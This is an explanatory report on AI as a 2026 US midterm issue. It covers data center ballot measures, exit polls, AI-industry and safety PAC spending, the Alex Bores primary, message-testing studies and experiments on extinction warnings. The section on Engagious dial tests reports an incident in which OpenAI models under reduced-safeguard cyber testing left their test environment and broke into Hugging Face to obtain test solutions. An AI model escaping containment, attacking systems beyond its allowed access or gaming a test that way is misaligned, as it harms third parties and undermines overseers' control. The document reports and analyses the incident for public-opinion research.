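The NBC question is hard to interpret because it combined AI with data centers. A voter angry about an electric bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence could both have answered "major". *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes the same figures, 23% "crucial" and 33% "major", as answers about data centers alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, since American networks have usually pooled their exit polling.

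Other issues mattered more to voters than AI. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, gas prices, corruption and the state of democracy topped voters' concerns. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll before the election found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

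How Republicans voted is a better guide to how much the issue mattered. Most of them told CBS News that they did not want a new data center in their area, but most of them still voted for Republican candidates after President Trump had spent the year promoting data centers. For these voters, party loyalty or some other issue mattered more. The share of people whose vote AI changed was therefore probably far smaller than the 56%.

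Even so, 23% is a lot of people to call anything related to AI "crucial". Such a result would have been surprising at the start of the year, when 43% of Americans told Blue Rose Research they had heard nothing about new data centers being built in their community. By August, candidates in both parties were running ads against data centers, and public opinion had gone from cautiously optimistic to mostly negative, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Data centers almost certainly became more salient during 2026, but it is unclear whether the salience of AI itself rose as much. A pollster could find out by asking The Argument's top-two question again.

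### Votes against data centers

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts for that day range from nearly 40 to 45, depending on which measures the trackers included. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia counted at least 50 measures for all of 2026, and that 46 of the 47 decided by November 4 favored limits.

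Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that, in total, 77% of voters sided against data center development. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted for restrictions. Ohio held about half of the contests, and Urbana and Hubbard passed outright bans there with 76% and 77% of the vote. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters decided not to require extra review of large industrial projects.

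Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that tech companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group is not neutral, but even if the true ratio was much lower, money did not decide these votes.

The record of 40 wins in 41 votes exaggerates how united the country is against data centers, because residents usually put a measure on the ballot where opposition is already strong. National surveys suggest the exaggeration is modest. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and an August Heatmap survey put the figure at 75% of the public, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

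The most common type of measure, especially in the Midwest, capped a data center's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others limited a facility's size, paused approvals for a period such as 180 days, or gave residents a say before construction. One Kansas measure put a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. None of these measures was a vote on AI safety, since a company could comply with all of them and still train a dangerous model elsewhere.

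People may nevertheless vote against a data center because they dislike AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for both rising energy prices and a fear of being replaced by AI. CBS News found some support for this. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data center in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

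The reasons people give are mostly local, though. A Washington Post reporter interviewed in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* put environmental concerns first, such as water, pollution and land use, followed by energy prices. Blue Rose Research showed people random pairs of concerns about data centers and asked which was worse. People chose higher utility bills most often, in 64% of the pairs that included them. The options did not include AI becoming dangerous, so the survey doesn't show how that concern would have ranked.

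In a more useful question from the same research, Blue Rose asked people whether they would support a data center near their community, and varied its source of power. With wind or solar power, 53% were in favor and 28% against. With coal or gas, 31% were in favor and 47% against. A solar-powered data center can train the same models as a gas-powered one, so people who objected to AI itself should have opposed both. Blue Rose worked with a climate coalition that had an interest in this result, and opinion hardened later in the year. Still, the result suggests that in early 2026 many opponents cared more about bills and pollution than about AI. General distrust of AI probably made them less willing to accept higher bills and pollution.

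### Candidates who ran on AI

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won the House at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate 56 to 44, and flipped six governorships, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Several of the winners had campaigned against data centers. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) reported that in Ohio, which Trump carried three times, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising a moratorium on new data centers, and Keisha Lance Bottoms won in Georgia after campaigning partly on the same idea.

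Hinojosa's opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had promised in 2025 to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development". As opinion turned, Abbott announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Hinojosa said the pause was "in name only", and Abbott lost. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also turned against data centers and lost a Senate race.

Fewer of the winners talked about dangers from AI itself. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes three:

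- William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, built a campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development.
- Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, has proposed banning superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable AI systems, along with an independent AI safety agency. El-Sayed was outspoken on data centers too.
- Scott Wiener, elected to the House from California, wrote several of the state's AI laws and wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify, with fines for companies that break them.

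These wins show that a candidate can hold strong views on AI safety and be elected, but not that the views won votes. Lawrence and El-Sayed also opposed data centers, so their results don't isolate the effect of either issue. Nearly every Democrat also had an advantage in 2026. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* pointed out. Polls on what voters cared about are very hard to reconcile with the view of Aidan Yao, an investment strategist, who told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. A better test would be whether Democrats who campaigned on AI gained more ground than Democrats in similar districts who didn't.

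One organizer's experience suggests that voters raised data centers, at least, without prompting. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time". An organizer hears from particular neighborhoods, but these conversations are closer to an open-ended survey question than to an exit poll.

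### What the AI industry's money bought

The AI industry's largest political fund was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It favors a single national framework for AI over separate state laws.

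The group concentrated on primaries, where few people vote and many candidates are unknown, so advertising has more effect. It spent $27.38 million on them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Early on, it claimed victories for both Democrats and Republicans in Illinois, North Carolina and Texas. One was Melissa Bean's win in a Democratic primary in Illinois, where the group had spent more than $1 million supporting her.

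Leading the Future's results were worse in November. Its Republican arm and another committee together spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost a seat that Republicans had held for over two decades. The Republican arm also spent more than $500,000 supporting each of two House candidates who lost, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* adds that most of the network's money went to candidates who were already expected to win, so its overall success rate is weak evidence of its influence.

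Groups that want stricter rules had mixed results too. Public First, which Anthropic funds, supported several Republicans who lost but did better with Democrats, and gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million opposing Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, who both lost. In a year when Democrats won almost every competitive race, the party of a group's candidates mattered more than the group's position on AI. Gomez's defeat is more informative, though it is only one race, because he lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who had $300,000 of support from the group.

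### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The most expensive fight over AI took place in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator and former computer engineer. He was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to be more transparent about safety. He campaigned for independent safety testing of frontier models and for emergency plans that included a possible kill switch. In April, his campaign also proposed taxing AI and paying the proceeds to the public to make up for lost jobs.

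Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Bores, the only candidate it had opposed so far that cycle. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, and for accepting donations from Palantir employees and help from rival PACs, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores cites concerns about the immigration work as the reason for leaving Palantir. The industry group wanted to stop a regulator, but it campaigned on immigration enforcement, presumably because it did not expect Democratic voters to punish a candidate for regulating AI.

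Bores also had rich supporters. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that by mid-June, groups that Anthropic partly funded had spent more than $10 million on the campaign, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. AI groups eventually spent over $27 million on the race, well over twice as much for Bores as against him.

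Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. The result is weak evidence that voters rejected AI safety or that the industry's money worked. Lasher was always the favorite, with endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor and at least $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making an underdog famous. Lasher also did not run as an ally of the industry. In the victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to protect children, jobs and the environment.

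A volunteer who canvassed for Bores thought voters were more open to talking about AI than professionals assumed. After about five shifts in the district, the volunteer reported that around 90% of the voters they spoke with were willing to have a full conversation about AI, which had not happened with any other issue in about 160 hours of canvassing since 2020. People responded well to being told, for example, that "we could lose control over it" or that the companies don't understand how their own systems work. The volunteer counted four to eight conversations an hour as persuasive, meaning the voter seemed at least 15% more likely to support Bores and took a leaflet or left their name.

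This account comes from one enthusiastic volunteer, who also judged which conversations had been persuasive. The volunteer spoke only to people who stopped to talk to a campaigner, in one of the richest and most educated districts in the country. No one was asked to rank extinction against unemployment, and a voter who agrees that "we" could lose control of AI may mean that a few companies will control it instead. People may also be willing to discuss AI without it mattering much to their vote. Davis's voters in Florida brought up data centers themselves, while the Manhattan voters were answering someone who had brought up AI.

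### Why salience matters for policy

Organized interests have more influence on issues that few people vote on. A legislator who opposes a popular but obscure AI rule will lose very few votes, while one who supports it may face a super PAC with $100 million. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking political risks on AI safety. To do that, Leading the Future did not need to persuade the public, and it could lose some races as long as other politicians noticed what happened to Bores.

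The 2025 fight over state AI laws shows how far policy can depart from public opinion. More than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy, and Congress almost unanimously rejected a moratorium on state regulation. Trump then issued an order against state AI laws anyway. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes the order as delivering a key industry priority. Trump could reasonably expect few voters to remember it at the next election.

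Data centers became an exception in 2026. Once voters cared about them, Abbott abandoned a position he had held a year earlier, and the industry lost local votes despite spending heavily. Public anger on that scale gives politicians a reason to act and also influences what they do. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy, though what shape it will take is unclear. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centers. Lawmakers could satisfy many of the voters in the exit poll with measures like this and still leave frontier models untested.

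## Which messages about AI risk do people find most persuasive?

In message tests, people find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction, but a real example can make the larger danger more believable. In American focus groups in July 2026, conservatives were unimpressed to hear that the heads of AI companies feared a catastrophe. In August, conservatives who heard how AI models had broken out of a test and attacked another company found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

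Campaigners run these tests because most voters who think AI could end humanity don't treat it as a voting issue, so a campaign has to open with something else or find a better way to explain the danger. The tests are good for comparing messages, but it would take an experiment with a control group to measure how much any of them changes people's minds.

### A ranking of 18 messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI risk would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in an online survey on October 20 and 21, 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist,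 until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

The survey used MaxDiff, the method Blue Rose Research uses to rank political issues. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

To see how these choices become scores, suppose a campaign has only five messages, about jobs, children, weapons, inequality and extinction. Each question shows four messages, so there are five possible questions, each leaving out one message. Ana answers all five consistently. She finds jobs the most compelling, then children, weapons, inequality and extinction.

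| Message left out | Ana's most compelling | Ana's least compelling |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Jobs | Inequality |
| Inequality | Jobs | Extinction |
| Weapons | Jobs | Extinction |
| Children | Jobs | Extinction |
| Jobs | Children | Extinction |

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times Ana picked it as least compelling from the number of times she picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times she saw it, which was four for each message. Jobs scores 4/4, or +1, children +0.25, weapons 0, inequality −0.25 and extinction −1.

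The campaign then averages each message's scores across everyone who took the survey. If half of them agreed with Ana and the other half put children ahead of jobs, those two messages would tie at about +0.63. The averages therefore show the order of the messages and roughly how far apart they are.

In the real survey, messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People tended to pick messages on the other three themes as the least compelling, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

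The messages about children were also the most consistent, as all three did well. Trippenbach and colleagues had reason to expect this from an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In that survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child developing a romantic relationship with an AI.

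Messages about jobs and children were strongest among people aged 65 and over, while those about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality did relatively well among people aged 25 to 34. Existential risk came fourth of six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds and second to last in some other groups, so the paper's abstract is exaggerating when it states that existential risk performed worst across all demographics.

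### What the ranking leaves open

MaxDiff scores are relative. Every question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" answer, so Ana's five scores must add up to zero. At least one must be negative even if she found every message gripping, and she could have produced the same scores if all five had bored her. The last-place ranking of the existential risk messages therefore doesn't show that they persuaded no one or put people off.

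The survey also had no control group of people who answered the same policy questions without seeing any messages, so it cannot show whether reading about jobs made anyone more favorable to regulation. Respondents chose the message that seemed most likely to make them act, which is much easier than acting, and the researchers did not measure whether they went on to sign a petition or call a representative.

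In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected this with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs could therefore win a MaxDiff test and still prompt few calls to Congress. Children's safety may be easier to turn into a political demand, since few parents would see it as a problem they could solve on their own.

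Each theme's score also depends on only three messages, so one badly written sentence can pull down a whole theme. This happened to mental health. Without the unpopular line about the therapist, the theme's average would have been about zero instead of below zero. Existential risk may have had a similar problem. A larger test, with perhaps 20 extinction messages from different writers, would better show whether people reject the subject or just those sentences.

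The authors have a professional interest in the subject. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their two co-authors are from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper recommends the sort of public campaign that such organizations run. But the authors also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last.

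### Why extinction messages might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological explanations. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defensive, so they play down the message and hold more tightly to what they already believe. Researchers have studied this reaction in settings such as cancer care and advertising. If it applies to AI, people would notice a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it.

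People also underestimate exponential growth. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on, without realizing that the last square alone will need more than nine quintillion grains. Some researchers expect AI progress to compound similarly, as AI systems help to build better ones. Someone who imagines steady progress instead will find a sudden AI takeover unrealistic.

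A third explanation is that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* give people something to picture, but may also make the danger seem like entertainment.

The last explanation for why messages about nearer harms persuade people is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In August 2025, the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and a lawsuit over a chatbot's role in his death. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero at about the same time. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 had little effect on searches for "AI extinction". The 2023 extinction statement produced a peak in those searches,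 but from a very low base.

The MaxDiff survey measured which messages people preferred but did not test any of these explanations for why. Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of the psychological theories "inferential". The search data are suggestive, but a burst of searches after a news story shows curiosity more than lasting concern.

Fear of death is one of the weaker explanations for these results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked third, even though weapons that could kill millions surely remind people of death too. The theme of children also did well, although focus group participants discussing it repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died.

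The paper does consider one awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. It explains the film's influence by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This is a reasonable defense of the idea that people need a personal reference, but not of the idea that people avoid thinking about death. If they did, viewers should have dismissed the film.

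Campaigners who do talk about extinction have the simpler explanation that most people have not heard the argument. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, described a "massive awareness gap with the public." Safety advocates have started working with online video creators to close that gap. For about a decade before that, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars mainly on persuading elite institutions.

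Some people change their minds when they hear the argument at length. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. The median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates the most. However, the 89 people who answered both surveys had chosen to attend and were far more worried beforehand than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey, and the study had no comparison group. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction makes people stop listening.

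### Warnings from company leaders

In a dial test, people listening to a speech or script turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't, so researchers can see which sentences work. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial-test focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on July 28 and 29, and the second was on August 13 and 20.

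In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. The writers hoped these warnings would persuade people because the three men run the companies that make the technology. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Conservatives may have suspected the executives of advertising their products or seeking favorable regulation, as David Sacks had been arguing for more than a year. Or they may have thought that someone who really feared a product would stop making it. Either way, the result is a problem for the common practice of supporting warnings about AI risk by pointing to who endorses them. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, for example, drew much of its force from its signatories.

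But academics also signed that statement, while the script relied only on company leaders. Conservatives might respond differently to Hinton or Bengio, who don't sell AI, or to a military officer. The first round is evidence that executives are poor messengers for this audience, but much weaker evidence about experts in general.

### The Hugging Face incident

Engagious rewrote the script between the two rounds, replacing the executives with an account of OpenAI's July incident. The main victim of that incident was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model the agent used. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own.

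OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. The attack took place over a weekend and involved tens of thousands of automated actions.

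According to Engagious, the new account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants stopped treating the future dangers as fearmongering, because something similar had already happened. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Several brought up science fiction, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

This result fits the idea that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. It fits less well with the idea that people avoid the subject of death, because they became more willing to listen even though the second script still warned of catastrophe.

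The comparison between the rounds is loose, though, because the incident was not the only change. The second script also included an admission that AI danger sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed some skeptics. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had fallen flat because users didn't think it was true of themselves, with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing". The new claim scored much better and may have made listeners more sympathetic to the rest of the script. The summary does not include the dial scores or the number of participants, so the size of the effect is unclear. It also does not name a sponsor. Focus groups are usually small, and one talkative participant can influence the others.

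A cleaner test would randomly assign people to scripts that differ only in the paragraph about the incident. Until someone runs that test, the Engagious result is promising but tentative.

Experts also disagree about what the incident shows. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes one expert asking what more evidence anyone needed that catastrophic risk was "a real and present danger". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to words like "rogue". She argued that people were mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy, and that OpenAI had directed the system to do the task and given it the access it needed.

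Both descriptions fit the known facts. Nothing suggests that the models meant any harm, but the argument for loss of control doesn't require malice. An attack on a company is still far less serious than the death of everyone, and a listener who accepts the first may not accept the second. The story may also alarm people more than it should if they don't know that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards.

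The incident may have had a wider effect on public opinion. Fortune (2026) suggested that it helped Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread in September by giving people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. Growing worry about data centers and jobs may have helped too. But at least three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, most of the people in Engagious' second round still hadn't heard of the incident. The share of Americans who said that AI could endanger humanity was also nearly the same in August 2025 and October 2026. The story seems to work when someone tells it to people directly, but most people don't get their news that way.

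### British dial tests

The best evidence from outside the United States is *UK Compass* (2026), a report on a study by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. Between November 27 and December 19, 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults, who listened to recordings of five messages in random order. While listening, they moved a slider between 0 and 100, starting at a neutral 50, to show how persuasive they found each message. They also gave each message a considered rating after hearing it.

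The messages supported different policies. One was that AI companies should get consent and pay before using people's creative work. Another was that there should be an independent regulator, and a third was that workers and unions should have a say. The long-term message combined a warning about runaway risks with a call to keep AI under human control. The innovation message was a promise of growth, with clear rules based on risk.

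| Message | Score ten seconds in | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | 53.9 | Above 67.1 |
| Innovation and growth | 62.5 | 67.1 |

The long-term message had the lowest score both when people started listening and when they finished, ending at 66.1. During the reflection period just afterwards, its average briefly fell to 49.7, just below neutral. But when people gave their considered ratings, it overtook the message about innovation. It reached 77 among those the researchers call Alarmed Populists, a worried and distrustful fifth of the public.

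The long-term message may have scored low partly because of how people used the slider. The workers message also fell below 50 in two of the six groups when it described global corporations replacing British workers. *UK Compass* interprets this as disapproval of the corporations, not the message. If so, some people may have moved the slider down during the long-term message because they disliked the thought of runaway AI. The report doesn't consider this possibility, though it would help explain why the ratings recovered.

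Another difficulty is that the messages differed in more than their subject. The copyright message blamed technology firms led by American billionaires and offered an obvious remedy. Its score rose 11.6 points in eight seconds around the line "that's not progress; it's robbery". The long-term message called for safeguards but gave little detail about them. *UK Compass* concludes that the best messages name someone responsible, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. This is plausible, but five messages are too few to establish it. A message about extinction that named a company and proposed a specific law might have done better.

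The survey is still useful because it is much larger than a set of focus groups and its results are broadly consistent with the American ranking. In both countries, people preferred messages about work and other familiar concerns to a warning about AI's long-term dangers.

The researchers also ran five focus groups in Britain in April 2026, with 48 participants in total. One woman called talk of losing control "scaremongering" and compared it to worries about computers failing in the year 2000. Another said "you can just turn it off". People did discuss the longer term when they could connect it to something specific, such as a data center near their town or AI that reads cancer scans.

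All of this and the MaxDiff survey came before the Hugging Face incident. Both studies would be worth repeating with the incident included.

### From problems to remedies

Engagious recommends presenting the argument in a particular order:

1. Start with present problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. Move on to emerging problems, using the Hugging Face incident as the example.
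3. Then describe future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI becomes a threat by itself.
4. Finish with what the government should do.

Starting with things people already worry about is meant to give the speaker more credibility when the subject turns to catastrophe. Engagious had planned this from the beginning, but it had not expected to need the second step, a real case. It found that listeners would not go straight from chatbots and power bills to the end of civilization. The third step covers human misuse before AI acting alone, which suits an audience in which most people worry more about misuse.

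Engagious does not report trying the parts in any other order, so the Hugging Face story might work just as well at the beginning, or without the opening about jobs and children.

Some campaign advice already follows a similar sequence. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, covers jobs, company liability and children before catastrophic risk. Even its suggested lines on catastrophic risk never mention extinction. They compare AI with cars, which must have working brakes and airbags, and say that companies should not be allowed to "grade their own homework".

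The most useful finding for legislators may be that people in the Engagious groups supported the remedies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. There were six:

- The Energy Department would test AI systems for risks.
- AI labs would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a kill switch to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
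- States could pass their own AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centers.

Several of these mainly protect against very large harms, so people may agree with them without being persuaded of the worst scenario, although persuading them could still affect how much they care. These participants had just heard a script in favor of safety rules, so they may have been more supportive than the average voter.

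The British results are similar. Support for the regulator message rose by 11 to 18 points in every group within about 12 seconds, as the recording reached the proposal for a body with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. The gap between groups narrowed from as much as 8.1 points to 2.7. People worried about loss of control want something close to this power to switch off dangerous AI systems, and it was popular in this message without any mention of runaway AI.

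The wording of remedies matters too. Conservatives in the American groups grudgingly accepted government action, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the measures, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised that AI would transform health, food production and the economy. Listeners did not believe many of the claims. They doubted that AI would solve its own demand for energy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Some of the conservative men raised a better objection, that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

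## Do extinction warnings raise support for regulation or distract from present harms?

Extinction warnings make people more worried about an AI catastrophe, and the largest experiments found no consistent sign that they make people less worried about present harms. Their effect on support for regulation is less certain. In one American experiment, articles about catastrophic risk raised support for a federal AI agency whether their tone was fearful or hopeful. Warnings about nearer harms, such as job losses or AI's energy use, also raise support for regulation slightly, but one team that surveyed people again roughly two months later found no remaining effect.

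Most of this evidence comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different texts. The groups should otherwise be alike, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text probably caused the difference.

### The distraction argument

Critics of extinction talk argue that attention is limited, so each headline, grant or hearing about a hypothetical catastrophe leaves less attention for the people AI is harming now. As early as 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that misguided fears about AI could send resources in the wrong direction. In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, also cites a *Washington Post* article from the same period in which critics thought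 that people worried about extinction were obsessing over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued similarly in Scientific American that extinction talk draws attention away from documented harms, and added that it serves the interests of technology companies. A House of Lords committee in Britain did not rule out a catastrophe, but it thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and wanted policymakers to deal first with cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes the committee's view and adds a complaint on behalf of the global South that wealthy countries try to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

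*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into two steps: that extinction talk has effects such as more hype, more investment and a bigger role for technology executives in the debate, and that these effects distract society from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it could also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. Even if extinction talk did attract investment, that alone would not stop anyone from working on bias or fraud. The point about executives is stronger, because companies that resist regulation and offer to police themselves could well draw attention away from the harm they are already doing.

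*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually reinforces another rather than distracting from it. For instance, a parent who has come to distrust AI companies because of chatbots may be more willing to believe that the same companies are careless about catastrophic risks.

Extinction warnings could distract institutions from present harms, as the critics argue, without distracting the public. Voters can worry about both superintelligence and fraud, but a funder has a fixed budget and a legislature has limited time, so a hearing on superintelligence may replace one on fraud.

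### What happened when people read extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract the public from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

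One of four groups read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated catastrophes, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and benefits. For each, they answered some or all of three questions: whether AI was capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

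| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
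| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four could have met that standard by luck. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

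The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms also rose in February, whereas distraction should have lowered them. The best evidence for distraction is from May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but that result narrowly missed the adjusted threshold for statistical significance. In June, with a larger sample, the difference was small and in the other direction. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

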